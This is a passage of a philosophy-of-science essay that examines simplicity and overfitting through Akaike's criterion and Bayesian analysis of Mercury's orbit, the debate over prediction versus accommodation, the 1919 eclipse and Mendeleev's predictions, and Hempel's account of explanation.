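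A sixth-degree polynomial can pass through any seven measurements taken at different heights, so Galileo could have found an exact fit even if he had misread his ruler every time. Real measurements combine a regular pattern with random errors, and a sufficiently flexible curve fits both, which is called overfitting. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at about noon fits these times roughly, and the hypothesis that it repeats a cycle of 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 fits them perfectly, but few people would use the cycle to predict when the bus will arrive on the fourth day.

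Preferring models with fewer adjustable quantities would protect against this, but a vague preference doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity.

### Akaike's criterion

The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out an exchange rate in 1973. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought it to the attention of other philosophers in 1994, as a reason to value simplicity that does not require nature to be simple. Akaike asked how well a fitted model would do on average with new data from the same source. His answer was to choose the model with the highest value of

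log L − k

Here L is the probability that the model gives to the existing data once its adjustable quantities have been set to their best values, and k is the number of those quantities. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a known variance σ² (the average squared size of an error), this is the same as choosing the model with the lowest value of

(squared misfit) / σ² + 2k

The squared misfit is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the curve. Suppose that a physicist has ten points with an error variance of 1, and fits three curves to them:

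| Curve | Adjustable quantities (k) | Squared misfit | Misfit + 2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Parabola | 3 | 8.4 | 14.4 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | 0 | 20.0 |

The ninth-degree curve fits perfectly and comes last. The line fits worst and should predict best.

To see why we add two for each adjustable quantity, suppose the true pattern is a straight line. The ten points scatter around it with a total squared misfit of 10 on average, one unit per point. A fitted line comes closer to the points because the physicist has chosen its height and slope to suit their particular errors. Each adjustable quantity absorbs one unit of misfit on average, which leaves 8. Now suppose the physicist measures ten new points at the same positions. Their errors are different, so each adjustment made to suit the old errors adds one unit on average, and the fitted line's misfit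 on the new points averages 12. This is 4 more than its misfit on the old points, or two units for each quantity. For a ninth-degree curve, the misfit rises from 0 on the old points to an average of 20 on the new ones.

The third quantity in the table's parabola reduced the misfit by only 0.6. Even a useless quantity would have reduced it by 1 on average, and Akaike's criterion requires a reduction of more than 2 to justify an extra quantity.

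The result holds on average, so it can mislead in a single case. If the truth is a line, random errors will make the parabola score better in about 16 percent of data sets, and collecting more points does not lower that percentage. Norton lists two further conditions for Akaike's general derivation. There must be enough data for a standard large-sample approximation to hold, and the true process must be one of the possibilities within the model. The second condition is a problem when comparing two models that have no possibilities in common, because it can hold for at most one of them. The three polynomials above need neither condition, because the size of the errors is known and each quantity multiplies a fixed power of x.

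The most important restriction for Jennings is that the new data must resemble the old. The physicist's new points were at the same positions as the old ones. The calculation doesn't cover points far outside that range, where Galileo's sixth-degree curve was most wrong, let alone a new type of observation. Much of general relativity's reputation comes from predicting the bending of starlight, and nobody could have estimated its success there by counting the adjustable quantities in a fit to planetary orbits.

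Norton also thinks that Forster and Sober went too far in extending the result to the choice between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's, because that dispute did not depend on random errors. This criticism seems right, since Akaike's penalty corrects only for the tendency of flexible models to fit noise. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, makes a related point against philosophers who cite science to justify their own preference for simple theories. Simplicity reduces errors from noise but not from systematic bias, and McIntyre thinks that unreliable philosophical intuitions are mostly biased. A simple model can even create an error, as Miller's straight-line correction for drift did. Extra adjustable quantities also don't always make predictions worse. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025), very complex AI models have lately outperformed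 simpler ones.

### Sharp predictions and Mercury's orbit

Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of confidence in a hypothesis, have a different argument for preferring simpler models. Suppose a friend known for pranks tosses a coin and gets five heads in a row. A fair coin would do this once in 32 attempts, and a two-headed coin would do it every time. The tosses therefore favor the two-headed coin by 32 to 1, although both hypotheses are consistent with them. Jefferys and Berger call the two-headed coin the simpler hypothesis because it allows only one outcome, whereas a fair coin allows any sequence. A model with many adjustable quantities is usually like the fair coin, because it can fit a wide range of results and so cannot give any of them a high probability.

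They apply this to the orbit of Mercury, using figures that Charles Lane Poor published in 1921. Poor was an astronomer at Columbia University who rejected relativity. He put the unexplained advance of Mercury's closest point to the Sun at 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty of 1.4, and reported relativity's prediction as 42.9. Astronomers of the time usually quoted a "probable error", which is 0.6745 times the modern standard deviation, so Jefferys and Berger take the standard deviation to be 2.0. (It is closer to 2.1, which makes little difference.)

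The rival is a Newtonian theory with an adjustable quantity, such as the mass of Vulcan, the flattening of the Sun, or the exponent in the law of gravity. In 1895, Simon Newcomb considered whether gravity might weaken by slightly more than the square of the distance. Raising the exponent from 2 to about 2.00000016 would account for the whole advance. To cover all these versions, Jefferys and Berger assign probabilities to the size of the extra advance. Small departures from Newton are more believable than large ones, so they use a bell curve centered on zero. They set its standard deviation, or width, at 50 arcseconds per century, because anything that moved Mercury's orbit by as much as 100 would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. This distribution is a prior, which represents what someone could reasonably have expected before seeing the measurement.

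Relativity gives a narrow bell curve around 42.9, with a height of about 0.16 at the observed 41.6. The Newtonian theory, after allowing for measurement error as well, gives a bell curve around zero with a width of √(50² + 2²) = 50.04 and a height of only 0.0056 at that point. The Bayes factor B is the first height divided by the second:

B = (50.04 / 2.0) × (0.810 / 0.708) ≈ 25.0 × 1.14 ≈ 28.6

The first ratio compares the widths of the two curves. The second compares how far each curve has fallen below its peak at 41.6. Nearly all of relativity's advantage comes from the widths, since the Newtonian theory spreads its probability over a range 25 times as wide. The factor is much smaller than the 10¹⁷ that Costa obtained against Newton's law plus Vulcan, because Jefferys and Berger let the rival theory match the observation arbitrarily closely and penalize it only for its flexibility.

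Choosing a width of 50 looks arbitrary, and someone who wanted to save Newton might hope to find a better one. Repeating the calculation for other widths gives these results:

| Width of the prior (arcseconds per century) | Bayes factor for relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 17,000 |
| 25 | 40 |
| 41.6 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 500 | 203 |

A narrow prior gives very little probability to an advance as large as 41.6, and a wide prior spreads its probability too thinly to give that value much. The best compromise is a width of about 41.6, the observed value, and even that lowers the factor only to 27.76. This figure assumes a bell curve, but Jefferys and Berger show that relativity is favored by at least 15 to 1 under any prior that is symmetric about zero and never rises with distance from it.

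The calculation assumes a symmetric prior, in which forward and backward shifts are equally likely. That suits a change to the exponent, which could go up or down, but a planet inside Mercury's orbit could only have moved Mercury's closest point forward. If the prior allows only forward shifts, the same probability covers half the range, and the guaranteed advantage falls to about 7.5 to 1. If the prior can have any shape, the guarantee disappears, because a Newtonian who had expected exactly 41.6 would do slightly better than relativity. The calculation therefore depends on an honest account of what the rival theory led people to expect beforehand, which is hard to give when the theory's defenders kept adjusting it.

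The odds a person should give relativity after the measurement are the Bayes factor multiplied by the odds they gave it before. Someone like Poor, who might have put the odds at 100 to 1 against relativity, would still have favored Newton by about 3.5 to 1.

Akaike's criterion also ranks relativity first on these figures, but narrowly. Relativity has no adjustable quantity, so its score is its squared misfit, (1.3 / 2.0)² = 0.4. The Newtonian theory has a misfit of 0 and one adjustable quantity, which gives it a score of 2. Akaike's penalty is the same for every adjustable quantity, while the Bayesian penalty grows with the range of values the quantity might have had.

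### Can a simpler model be less probable?

The Mercury calculation leaves out how plausible each theory was at the start. In 1921 the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed that scientists should judge this before seeing any data, giving a higher probability to equations with fewer adjustable quantities. Scientists would then try simple laws first and move on to complicated ones as the simple ones failed. Jeffreys later admitted that he did not know whether anyone would ever state the rule precisely enough to assign a probability to every law.

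Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, recounts that Popper objected to the proposal because simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. Curves show why. The general equation for a parabola is

y = a + bx + cx²

A straight line is the special case of this equation in which c is zero. If the truth is a line, it also belongs to the family of curves that the equation covers, so the line cannot be more probable than the whole family. Likewise, "the next card is the ace of spades" cannot be more probable than "the next card is a spade".

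Defenders of Wrinch and Jeffreys can answer by comparing the line only with parabolas that curve, where c is not zero. The two hypotheses then exclude each other, and the line may be more probable, but the rules of probability don't require it to be. Someone has to justify giving the single value c = 0 more weight than the infinitely many other values combined. Physicists sometimes have a reason to do so, for example when any other value would require a force for which they have no evidence. Without such a reason, the rule assumes the preference it was supposed to justify. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further and rejects the claim that the simpler of two theories is more probable, other things being equal.

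Popper's objection also shows that Jennings's "parsimony" is ambiguous, because it covers both few assumptions and few adjustable quantities. The line has one adjustable quantity fewer than the parabola but one more assumption, that c is zero, so a scientist who wants few of both has conflicting aims. Dropping an assumption can never make a model less probable, because it leaves less to be wrong about. For the same reason, fixing an adjustable quantity, which adds an assumption, can never make a model more probable.

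Sober draws a related distinction between a razor of silence and a razor of denial. Nineteenth-century astronomers who did not need Vulcan for their calculations could leave it out without saying whether it existed. Denying that the planet existed was a further claim, and they needed the failed searches to support it. When Jennings strips a model of assumptions that contribute no predictions, he needs only the razor of silence, which is much easier to defend.

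### The language of description

The number of adjustable quantities in a law depends on which variables a scientist decides to plot, so counting them is less objective than it looks. Norton simulates data from the simplest possible law, y = x, with very little error, and then relabels the horizontal axis with z, the angle whose sine is x. The law becomes y = sin z, which no polynomial of finite degree equals. Polynomials up to the fourth degree fit the relabeled points well, but their predictions fail as soon as they go beyond the range of the data. A scientist who started with z and tried polynomials of increasing degree would never reach the law that is a straight line in x.

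This kind of relabeling is routine. Engineers can compare cars by their speed or by the time they take to cover a fixed distance, and a relationship that is a straight line when plotted against speed becomes a curve when plotted against time. Akaike's criterion helps a scientist choose among the families of curves being considered, but it doesn't determine which families to consider.

A model with few adjustable quantities can still be very flexible. The curve y = A sin(Bx) has only two, as a straight line does, but when B is very large the curve swings up and down so fast that it can be made to pass as close as desired to almost any set of points. Akaike's simple penalty fails badly for this curve because the large-sample approximation behind it assumes that the data restrict each quantity to values near a single best one. The Bayesian calculation works better because it depends on how widely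 a model spreads its predictions, not on the number of symbols in the formula. But it still needs a prior, and whether a prior is evenly spread depends on which variable is used.

How simple a theory is to describe also depends on the mathematics people have learned. In 1920 the American astronomer George Ellery Hale wrote in a letter that the complications of relativity were "altogether too much for my comprehension". By 1973 the standard textbook on general relativity presented it as the theory with the simplest geometric foundation that physicists had ever conceived, and Newton's theory as the complicated one. The predictions of the two theories had not changed, but mathematicians had developed a geometric language in which Einstein's theory is shorter to state than Newton's.

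### Does simplicity stand in for something else?

Norton concludes that no general principle of simplicity leads to the truth. When an appeal to simplicity works, he argues, it is shorthand for particular facts that everyone involved already knows. He imagines a line of alternating left and right bird tracks across smooth sand. The simplest hypothesis is that one bird made them. Two one-legged birds could also have made them, one hopping behind the other, but nobody takes this seriously. Farther along the beach, dozens of tracks cross each other. One bird could have made them all, but here everyone assumes a flock. People who always chose the hypothesis with the fewest birds would get the second case wrong. In both cases, people rely on knowing that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

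Norton's scientific examples follow the same pattern. When nineteenth-century astronomers sighted a new comet, they first fitted a parabola to its path, then an ellipse if the parabola failed, and finally a hyperbola. If they had tried the simplest curves first, they would have begun with a straight line, or at least a circle, which has fewer adjustable quantities than a parabola. They began with a parabola because they knew that gravity produces these three curves and that most comets travel on very elongated orbits. Near the Sun, where people can see a comet, such an orbit is almost indistinguishable from a parabola. Norton suggests that they tried the ellipse next because a comet on an ellipse returns, giving people more chances to see it.

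Background facts can also determine which variables to plot. If a signal weakens because a medium absorbs it, the logarithm of its intensity falls in a straight line with distance. If it weakens because it spreads out through space, the logarithm of its intensity falls in a straight line with the logarithm of distance. A physicist who knows which process is at work will choose the axes that make the true law simple, so the simplest curve will be the right one. A physicist who wrongly assumes absorption will choose axes that don't suit the true law, and the simplest curve on them will be a poor guide to it.

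Norton's view is awkward for Jennings, who writes that science has only two criteria, "parsimony and comparison against observation". If Norton is right, parsimony is largely a summary of what scientists have learned by comparing models against observation. Jennings could accept this without much loss, because the facts about comets and birds come from models that have themselves predicted well. But that leaves the question of how scientists chose those models. Astronomers learned that comets follow elongated orbits from a finite number of sightings, and endless other generalizations would have fit the same sightings. If they set the others aside as needlessly complicated, they were relying on simplicity before they had the background facts. Norton would answer that still earlier facts guided that choice. But the chain of facts has to begin somewhere, and the first generalization in it faces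 Hume's problem of induction.

Another reason to start with simple models is that new data can expose their errors quickly, even if simple models are no closer to the truth. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. If that straight line was wrong, new data would soon show it, whereas a tenth-degree polynomial could be adjusted to fit a great deal of contrary evidence first. Norton regards starting with the simplest hypothesis as good advice even in a world where simpler hypotheses are no more likely to be true. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has tried to prove the stronger claim that people who always hold to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence will reach the truth faster than people who don't. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, favors this approach in the notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016), and thinks experience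 flatly contradicts any hope that the truth is simple. But Shalizi does not yet find the proofs compelling, because of how Kelly and his collaborators have had to define "complexity" and "faster".

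## Does predicting something new count for more than fitting what is already known?

A simple model is easy to refute, but only with new data. Jennings regards new data as the real test of any model, and thinks the surest way to get a model accepted is to make a striking prediction that succeeds. His examples are the quark model, which physicists accepted after discovering the J/ψ particle in 1974, and the big bang, which they accepted after detecting the faint microwave radiation left over from it.

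Few philosophers object to the claim that a model has to imply something about observations nobody has made yet, since otherwise nobody can test it further. Predictivism is the separate claim that an observation supports a model more if the model predicted it than if the modeler already knew about it. Philosophers have argued about predictivism since the 1840s. They use the term "accommodation" for fitting a model to observations already known.

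### Whewell against Mill

The English scholar William Whewell thought that when a theory correctly predicts something surprising, luck cannot explain the success, so the theory must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). One argument for Mill's view is that whether an observation follows from a theory is a question of logic, so it doesn't depend on when the observation was made. General relativity implies the same extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit whether astronomers measured it before or after the theory appeared in 1915.

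John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill in 1921 and explained why people think otherwise. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason gives the hypothesis extra support. Someone who proposes it to fit the data may have no other reason. Many Bayesians take a similar view. When Jefferys and Berger calculated how strongly Mercury's orbit favored relativity, the result depended on how widely each theory's predictions were spread, but not on when anyone made the measurement.

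Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, agreed with Whewell. He judged research programmes rather than single theories. In a research programme, scientists keep a core of assumptions and change the auxiliary ones around it. In his view, a programme makes progress only if these changes lead to the discovery of new facts. Le Verrier's proposal of a planet beyond Uranus led to such a discovery, but his proposal of one inside Mercury's orbit did not.

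Some philosophers have gone further and denied that facts used to build a model support it at all. Ronald Giere argued that such facts could not have refuted the model. Mayo's counterexample is a class's average test score. A teacher who calculates the average from the students' scores will get a number that fits them, whatever the scores are. But a false number would not have fit, so the scores completely establish the teacher's hypothesis about the average, even though the teacher built it from them.

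Patrick Maher supplied the best-known example in favor of prediction in 1988. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and forecasts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and gets the first 99 right. Both now forecast heads, on the same evidence, but nearly everyone would trust only the second person. Suppose that the odds of anyone having a reliable way to foresee coin tosses are one in a billion. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. After 99 successes, the odds that the second person has a reliable method are

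10⁻⁹ / (1.6 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ to 1

The person who watched the tosses could have recited them with or without such a method, so those odds stay at one in a billion.

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. If both people forecast that the pattern will continue, their forecasts seem about equally good. Anyone can see the pattern, so nobody needs the second person's success as a sign that one exists. So the order of events matters in Maher's original example only because it is evidence that a reliable method exists.

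### Penny and Annie

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) reach a similar conclusion about ordinary data. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same measurements. Penny forms her theory from the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie waits for all the data before fitting hers. Annie's close fit does not show whether she overfitted. Penny cannot have fitted the random errors in the later measurements, because she had not yet seen them.

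In the earlier example of ten points scattered around a straight line, the fitted line had an average squared misfit of 12 on new points, and the ninth-degree polynomial had one of 20. Suppose Penny reports a misfit of 12 on the new points but keeps her formula secret. A ninth-degree polynomial would do that well only about 18 percent of the time, so her success is moderate evidence that she used something simpler. If she publishes the formula, however, the order in which she worked adds no further evidence, because anyone can count the formula's adjustable quantities and calculate its score on Akaike's criterion.

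On this view, a correct prediction deserves extra weight only from people who don't know how the modeler fitted the data. Hitchcock and Sober do not estimate how often scientists are in that position. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, reply that scientists never have complete knowledge of a theory and its evidence, so prediction keeps some of its value in practice. They also doubt that the argument extends far beyond curve fitting. One of Hitchcock and Sober's examples is a woman who measures her desk and then hypothesizes that it is about 150 centimeters wide. She is right to measure first, but her hypothesis involves very little theory.

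Peter Lipton warned that scientists may fudge larger theories, bending them to fit results they already know. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, a few defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. No formula measures how badly this proposal fits with everything else chemists believed, and the person who proposes such a change is often a poor judge of it. A successful prediction at least shows that nobody bent the theory to fit that result.

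### Known facts that nobody used

Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, argue that this debate should focus on whether scientists needed a fact to fix some part of the theory, not on whether they already knew the fact.

One example is the wave theory of light, which does not determine the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate that wavelength by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands. The bands are excellent evidence for the wavelength if light is a wave, but they give no extra reason to believe that light is a wave, because the physicists used them to work out the wavelength. Once the wavelength is known, the theory implies a definite pattern for light passing through a single slit. That pattern supports the wave theory itself, even if someone recorded it years earlier.

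Jennings's word "future" is too strict by this standard, because observations that played no part in building a model can test it just as well. Mercury's orbit seems to be such a case, but it's hard to establish what a scientist used. The philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour found a letter from 1915 which strongly suggests that Einstein did use Mercury's orbit in choosing the equations of general relativity. Scerri and Worrall could reply that he didn't need to, if some other route led to the same equations. Future observations don't raise these questions, because nobody could have used them to build the model.

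### The problem of old evidence

Bayesians who want to count Mercury's orbit as evidence face a technical difficulty. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a theory T after an observation E as

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

By 1915 astronomers had known of the extra advance in Mercury's orbit for over half a century. If they were certain of it, its probability, P(E), was 1. P(E | T) was also 1, because assuming the theory is true would not make them less certain of the advance. Bayes' theorem then reduces to P(T | E) = P(T), so the advance did not make general relativity more probable. Yet physicists have generally considered it the strongest early evidence for the theory.

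Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that the new evidence was the discovery that relativity implies the advance of Mercury's perihelion, which nobody knew until Einstein did the calculation. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, objects that this makes a mathematical result the evidence for a theory of gravity, when physicists took the evidence to be Mercury's motion. Garber may be right about what made people more confident in 1915. But something can raise confidence in a theory without being evidence for it, as a drug might in Howson's example.

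Howson's solution is to leave the fact out of the background knowledge and ask how strongly each theory would then lead someone to expect it. Comparing the two answers gives the likelihood ratio again, with a large advantage for relativity. But it is hard to decide what else to leave out. An astronomer who had never heard of Mercury's extra advance would not have heard of Vulcan either, and might have had a higher opinion of Newton's law. Still, the solution seems good enough for comparing two theories on one fact, which scientists can usually do without reconstructing a whole alternative history.

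### What physicists cited after the 1919 eclipse

General relativity implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian amount. British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe off West Africa. Two sets of results supported Einstein's prediction. The astronomers discarded a third, from Sobral, because they judged that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The announcement of these results made Einstein world-famous.

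Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, examined the reasons scientists gave one another. In the first two or three years, most physicists who commented in print gave light bending and Mercury's orbit equal weight. Experts later ranked Mercury higher, because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation depended on a deeper part of the theory. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave extra credit because the prediction came first. The astronomer Donald Menzel did the same in a 1929 review.

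Brush even thinks light bending was weaker evidence at first because it was new. Theorists had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's orbit without finding anything plausible, but they had barely begun to look for other explanations of light bending. About ten years passed before Einstein's supporters could plausibly claim that no other theory accounted for the measurements. Brush admits that physicists rarely made this argument explicitly.

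Other scientists accepted relativity for different reasons. Californian astronomers who had doubted it began to defend it after their own measurements agreed with it, particularly those from the 1922 eclipse. Eddington was convinced before he sailed to observe the 1919 eclipse. Einstein told a student that if the result had contradicted relativity, he would have been "sorry for the dear Lord", because the theory was correct.

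Published reasons are an imperfect guide to what persuaded people, and they are scarce. In the national studies that Brush tabulated, historians gave a reason for only 26 of 137 supporters of relativity. But if physicists had thought it mattered whether the theory or the observation came first, more of them would probably have mentioned it. Brush concludes that the main benefit of a successful new prediction is publicity, which led physicists to take seriously a theory they might otherwise have ignored.

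Testing a prediction also carries a risk that accommodation avoids, because experimenters who know what a theory predicts may bias their results. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted at the start of Mayo's chapter *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, pointed out that even when a theorist makes a prediction without knowing the experimental result, the experimenter knows the prediction. Some physicists suspect that the 1919 observers exaggerated their agreement with Einstein. Experimenters can also be biased against a theory. The American astronomer Heber Curtis, who disliked relativity, had one photographic plate from a 1918 eclipse that agreed with it very well, but he averaged it with another plate that showed no effect and declared Einstein wrong. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) argues that accommodation has an advantage here, since researchers are less likely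 to have manipulated data to suit a theory that did not yet exist. Blind analysis reduces the risk of bias when testing predictions.

### What chemists cited for Mendeleev's table

Brush had earlier found one case in which scientists did seem to reward prediction. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight so that similar ones recurred at regular intervals. He left gaps for undiscovered elements, and in 1871 he described three of them in detail. Chemists discovered gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, and all three had properties much like those he had described.

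Maher argued that only predictivism can explain how Mendeleev's successful predictions affected chemists. By his account, they were skeptical in 1871, but after two of the predicted elements were found, they confidently expected the third, and in 1882 the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal. The table had already accommodated 62 elements, so Maher thought two more could hardly have changed anyone's mind unless predictions counted for much more than fitting known elements.

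Scerri and Worrall checked the citation for the medal. The Royal Society awarded it jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had essentially the same table but had predicted no new elements. In the citation, the Society praised the "marvellous regularity" among elements that chemists already knew, and did not mention gallium or scandium. This leaves Maher with no direct evidence that attitudes had changed.

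Brush used broader evidence, the journals and textbooks of the period, and found that chemists mentioned the periodic law much more often after the discovery of gallium, mostly in connection with the prediction. He concluded that many of them gave extra credit for predicting an element, though not 31 times as much, the ratio implied by Maher's comparison of two elements with 62. Scerri and Worrall reply that the accommodations played an equal role. One was argon, an unreactive gas discovered in the 1890s, which chemists eventually fitted into the table by adding a new group. But Kragh (2011), in *The Periodic Table in a National Context*, found that its predictions were mainly what attracted Danish chemists to the system. In 1877 the English chemist William Crookes wrote that he awaited the element later named germanium for what it would reveal about the theory. Together, this evidence supports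 Brush's moderate claim better than it supports Maher's claim or the view that prediction made no difference.

Chemists had reason to be impressed when newly discovered elements filled the gaps in Mendeleev's table. He produced at least 65 versions of it, published and unpublished, so a chemist had reason to wonder how much he had adjusted it to fit the known elements. The new elements answered that worry because he could not have adjusted the table to fit them. Scerri and Worrall still have a point about the logic. Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction, and they find it bizarre to suppose that the element would have supported the table less if he had found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published the table.

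He also made many predictions that failed. He expected gallium's melting point to fall between those of aluminum and indium, but it melts at about 30 °C. In 1904 he predicted an element lighter than hydrogen, with an atomic weight of 0.17, which he thought made up the ether. Even the successes may have depended less on the table than they seem to. According to *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions*, Lecoq de Boisbaudran and another chemist, Per Cleve, predicted gallium and scandium from an older scheme that grouped similar elements in threes. The table's more distinctive successes were the prediction of germanium and the correction of uranium's atomic weight from 120 to 240.

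### Copernicus, Kepler and Jennings's own predictions

Jennings calls his account of science a model too, and draws four predictions from it:

1. New models will replace older ones when, and only when, they have more predictive power.
2. Replacement will be fastest in the fields with the most new and distinct observations.
3. The older models will remain good approximations for a limited range of observations.
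4. The new models will have very different philosophical implications from the old.

The change from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's fits the last two. People still treat the Earth as fixed when they give directions, and the idea that the Earth is one planet among several overturned the older picture of the universe. But Jennings uses this case, along with relativity and quantum mechanics, to illustrate both patterns, so it is hardly an independent test of them. He gives no figures for the second prediction.

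Copernicus's theory is a hard case for the idea that models should be judged by how accurately they predict. The historian Owen Gingerich compared old planetary almanacs with modern calculations of the planets' actual positions. For Mars, almanacs in both the Ptolemaic and the Copernican traditions could be off by up to about 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon, so an astronomer choosing by accuracy in 1560 had no clear reason to prefer Copernicus.

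Copernicus needed fewer assumptions than Ptolemy to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backward. The planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but from time to time each one stops and moves backward for a while. Ptolemy put each planet on a small circle whose center travels around the Earth on a larger one, and he had to work out the speeds on both circles from the observed backward motions. If the Earth orbits the Sun, it must regularly overtake the slower outer planets, and the faster inner planets must overtake the Earth. A planet appears to move backward during each of these passes. Scerri and Worrall count the backward motion as strong support for Copernicus, although people had observed it for centuries. Copernicus still needed small circles of his own to get the details right.

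Kepler is a much easier case. Working from Tycho Brahe's observations, he replaced the circles with ellipses, and his *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627 cut the errors for Mars to about 10 arcminutes, a thirtieth of the earlier maximum. He also predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on November 7, 1631. He died the year before, but Pierre Gassendi saw it from Paris that day. Astronomers adopted Kepler's tables over the following decades, which fits Jennings's first prediction.

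The long delay before most astronomers accepted a moving Earth also fits the words "only when". But many sixteenth-century astronomers switched to tables calculated from Copernicus's model without gaining much accuracy. A few people, including Kepler, accepted a moving Earth decades before his more accurate tables existed. He might never have produced those tables if he had waited for such accurate predictions before accepting it. Jennings could answer that Copernicus's model already had more predictive power, since it implied that Venus would show a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's arrangement ruled out. That was true in 1543, but nobody could check the prediction until Galileo observed Venus through a telescope in 1610.

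Jennings also writes that if a new model doesn't have more predictive power overall, "its adoption is a mistake". That is sensible advice about which models to adopt, but it doesn't predict what scientists will do. If we treat every exception as a mistake by the scientists, no episode in the history of science could count against his first prediction.

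## Is anything lost by leaving out explanation?

Kepler accepted a moving Earth decades before it gave him better tables of planetary positions, partly because it explained why the planets sometimes appear to move backward. Jennings's definition leaves out explanation, so by that standard Kepler's reason didn't count. Many scientists would object, because they think explaining things is their job.

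### The impression of understanding

Jennings objects that people differ in what gives them the impression of understanding. Some physicists are satisfied with the equations of quantum mechanics. Others feel they need the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Some people think the theory of evolution only describes how species arose, while intelligent design explains it. If the purpose of science were to explain, Jennings argues, nobody could settle such disputes except by decree. He therefore thinks scientists should rank models by their predictions and simplicity, which he considers objective criteria. He also warns that explanations are seductive, and considers "explains everything, but predicts nothing" the worst insult to a model.

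The insult is fair, but it shows only that a feeling of understanding is not enough to make a model good. The rest of the argument assumes that explanation is just that feeling. By the same reasoning, someone could define a proof as whatever convinces a listener, note that listeners differ, and remove proof from mathematics. Mathematicians avoid this by defining a proof without mentioning the listener, and philosophers have tried to do the same for explanation. Jennings is also stricter with explanation than with simplicity, keeping simplicity as a criterion even though Hale found relativity hopelessly complicated and later physicists found it simple.

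People's impressions may also vary less than he suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* cites two psychological studies that found common patterns. In one, people preferred explanations based on relationships that still hold when circumstances change. In the other, they preferred the description of a cause that made the largest difference to the probability of its effect. In both cases, people preferred features of the world that a definition of explanation could include without mentioning anyone's feelings.

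Most people think Newton explained the motions of the planets, while Ptolemy and Copernicus only described them. Jennings replies that Newton's ideas are simply more abstract, or farther removed from the observations, and that people who grow up with such a model take it for an explanation. But abstraction can't be the whole difference, because rewriting Ptolemy's circles as a sum of waves would make them more abstract without explaining anything more. Newton's laws, unlike Ptolemy's circles, can be used to calculate how the planets would move if the Sun were twice as heavy, and they also apply to tides and falling stones. Copernicus also did more than describe, since he explained the planets' backward motion with a model hardly more abstract than Ptolemy's.

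### Hempel's argument form

The German-born philosopher Carl Hempel gave the most influential definition of explanation that doesn't mention a hearer. He and Paul Oppenheim published it in 1948, and Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, developed it further in 1965. In its basic version, an explanation is an argument of this form:

1. Particular facts: C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ
2. General laws: L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ
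3. Therefore the event E occurred.

The premises must be true, E must follow from them logically, and the deduction must need at least one of the laws. Hempel's example comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing dishes when he saw soap bubbles grow from under some upturned glasses and then shrink back. The particular facts are that the glasses were hot, that they had trapped cool air, and that soapy water sealed their rims. The laws describe how heat passes between bodies and how gases expand. Together, the facts and laws imply that the air would warm and push the soap film outward, then draw it back as everything cooled. In Hempel's view, people understand an event when they see that it was to be expected.

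A prediction can have the same form as an explanation. If Dewey had known the facts and laws beforehand, he could have deduced that the bubbles would appear. Hempel defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, given the same information early enough. He left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

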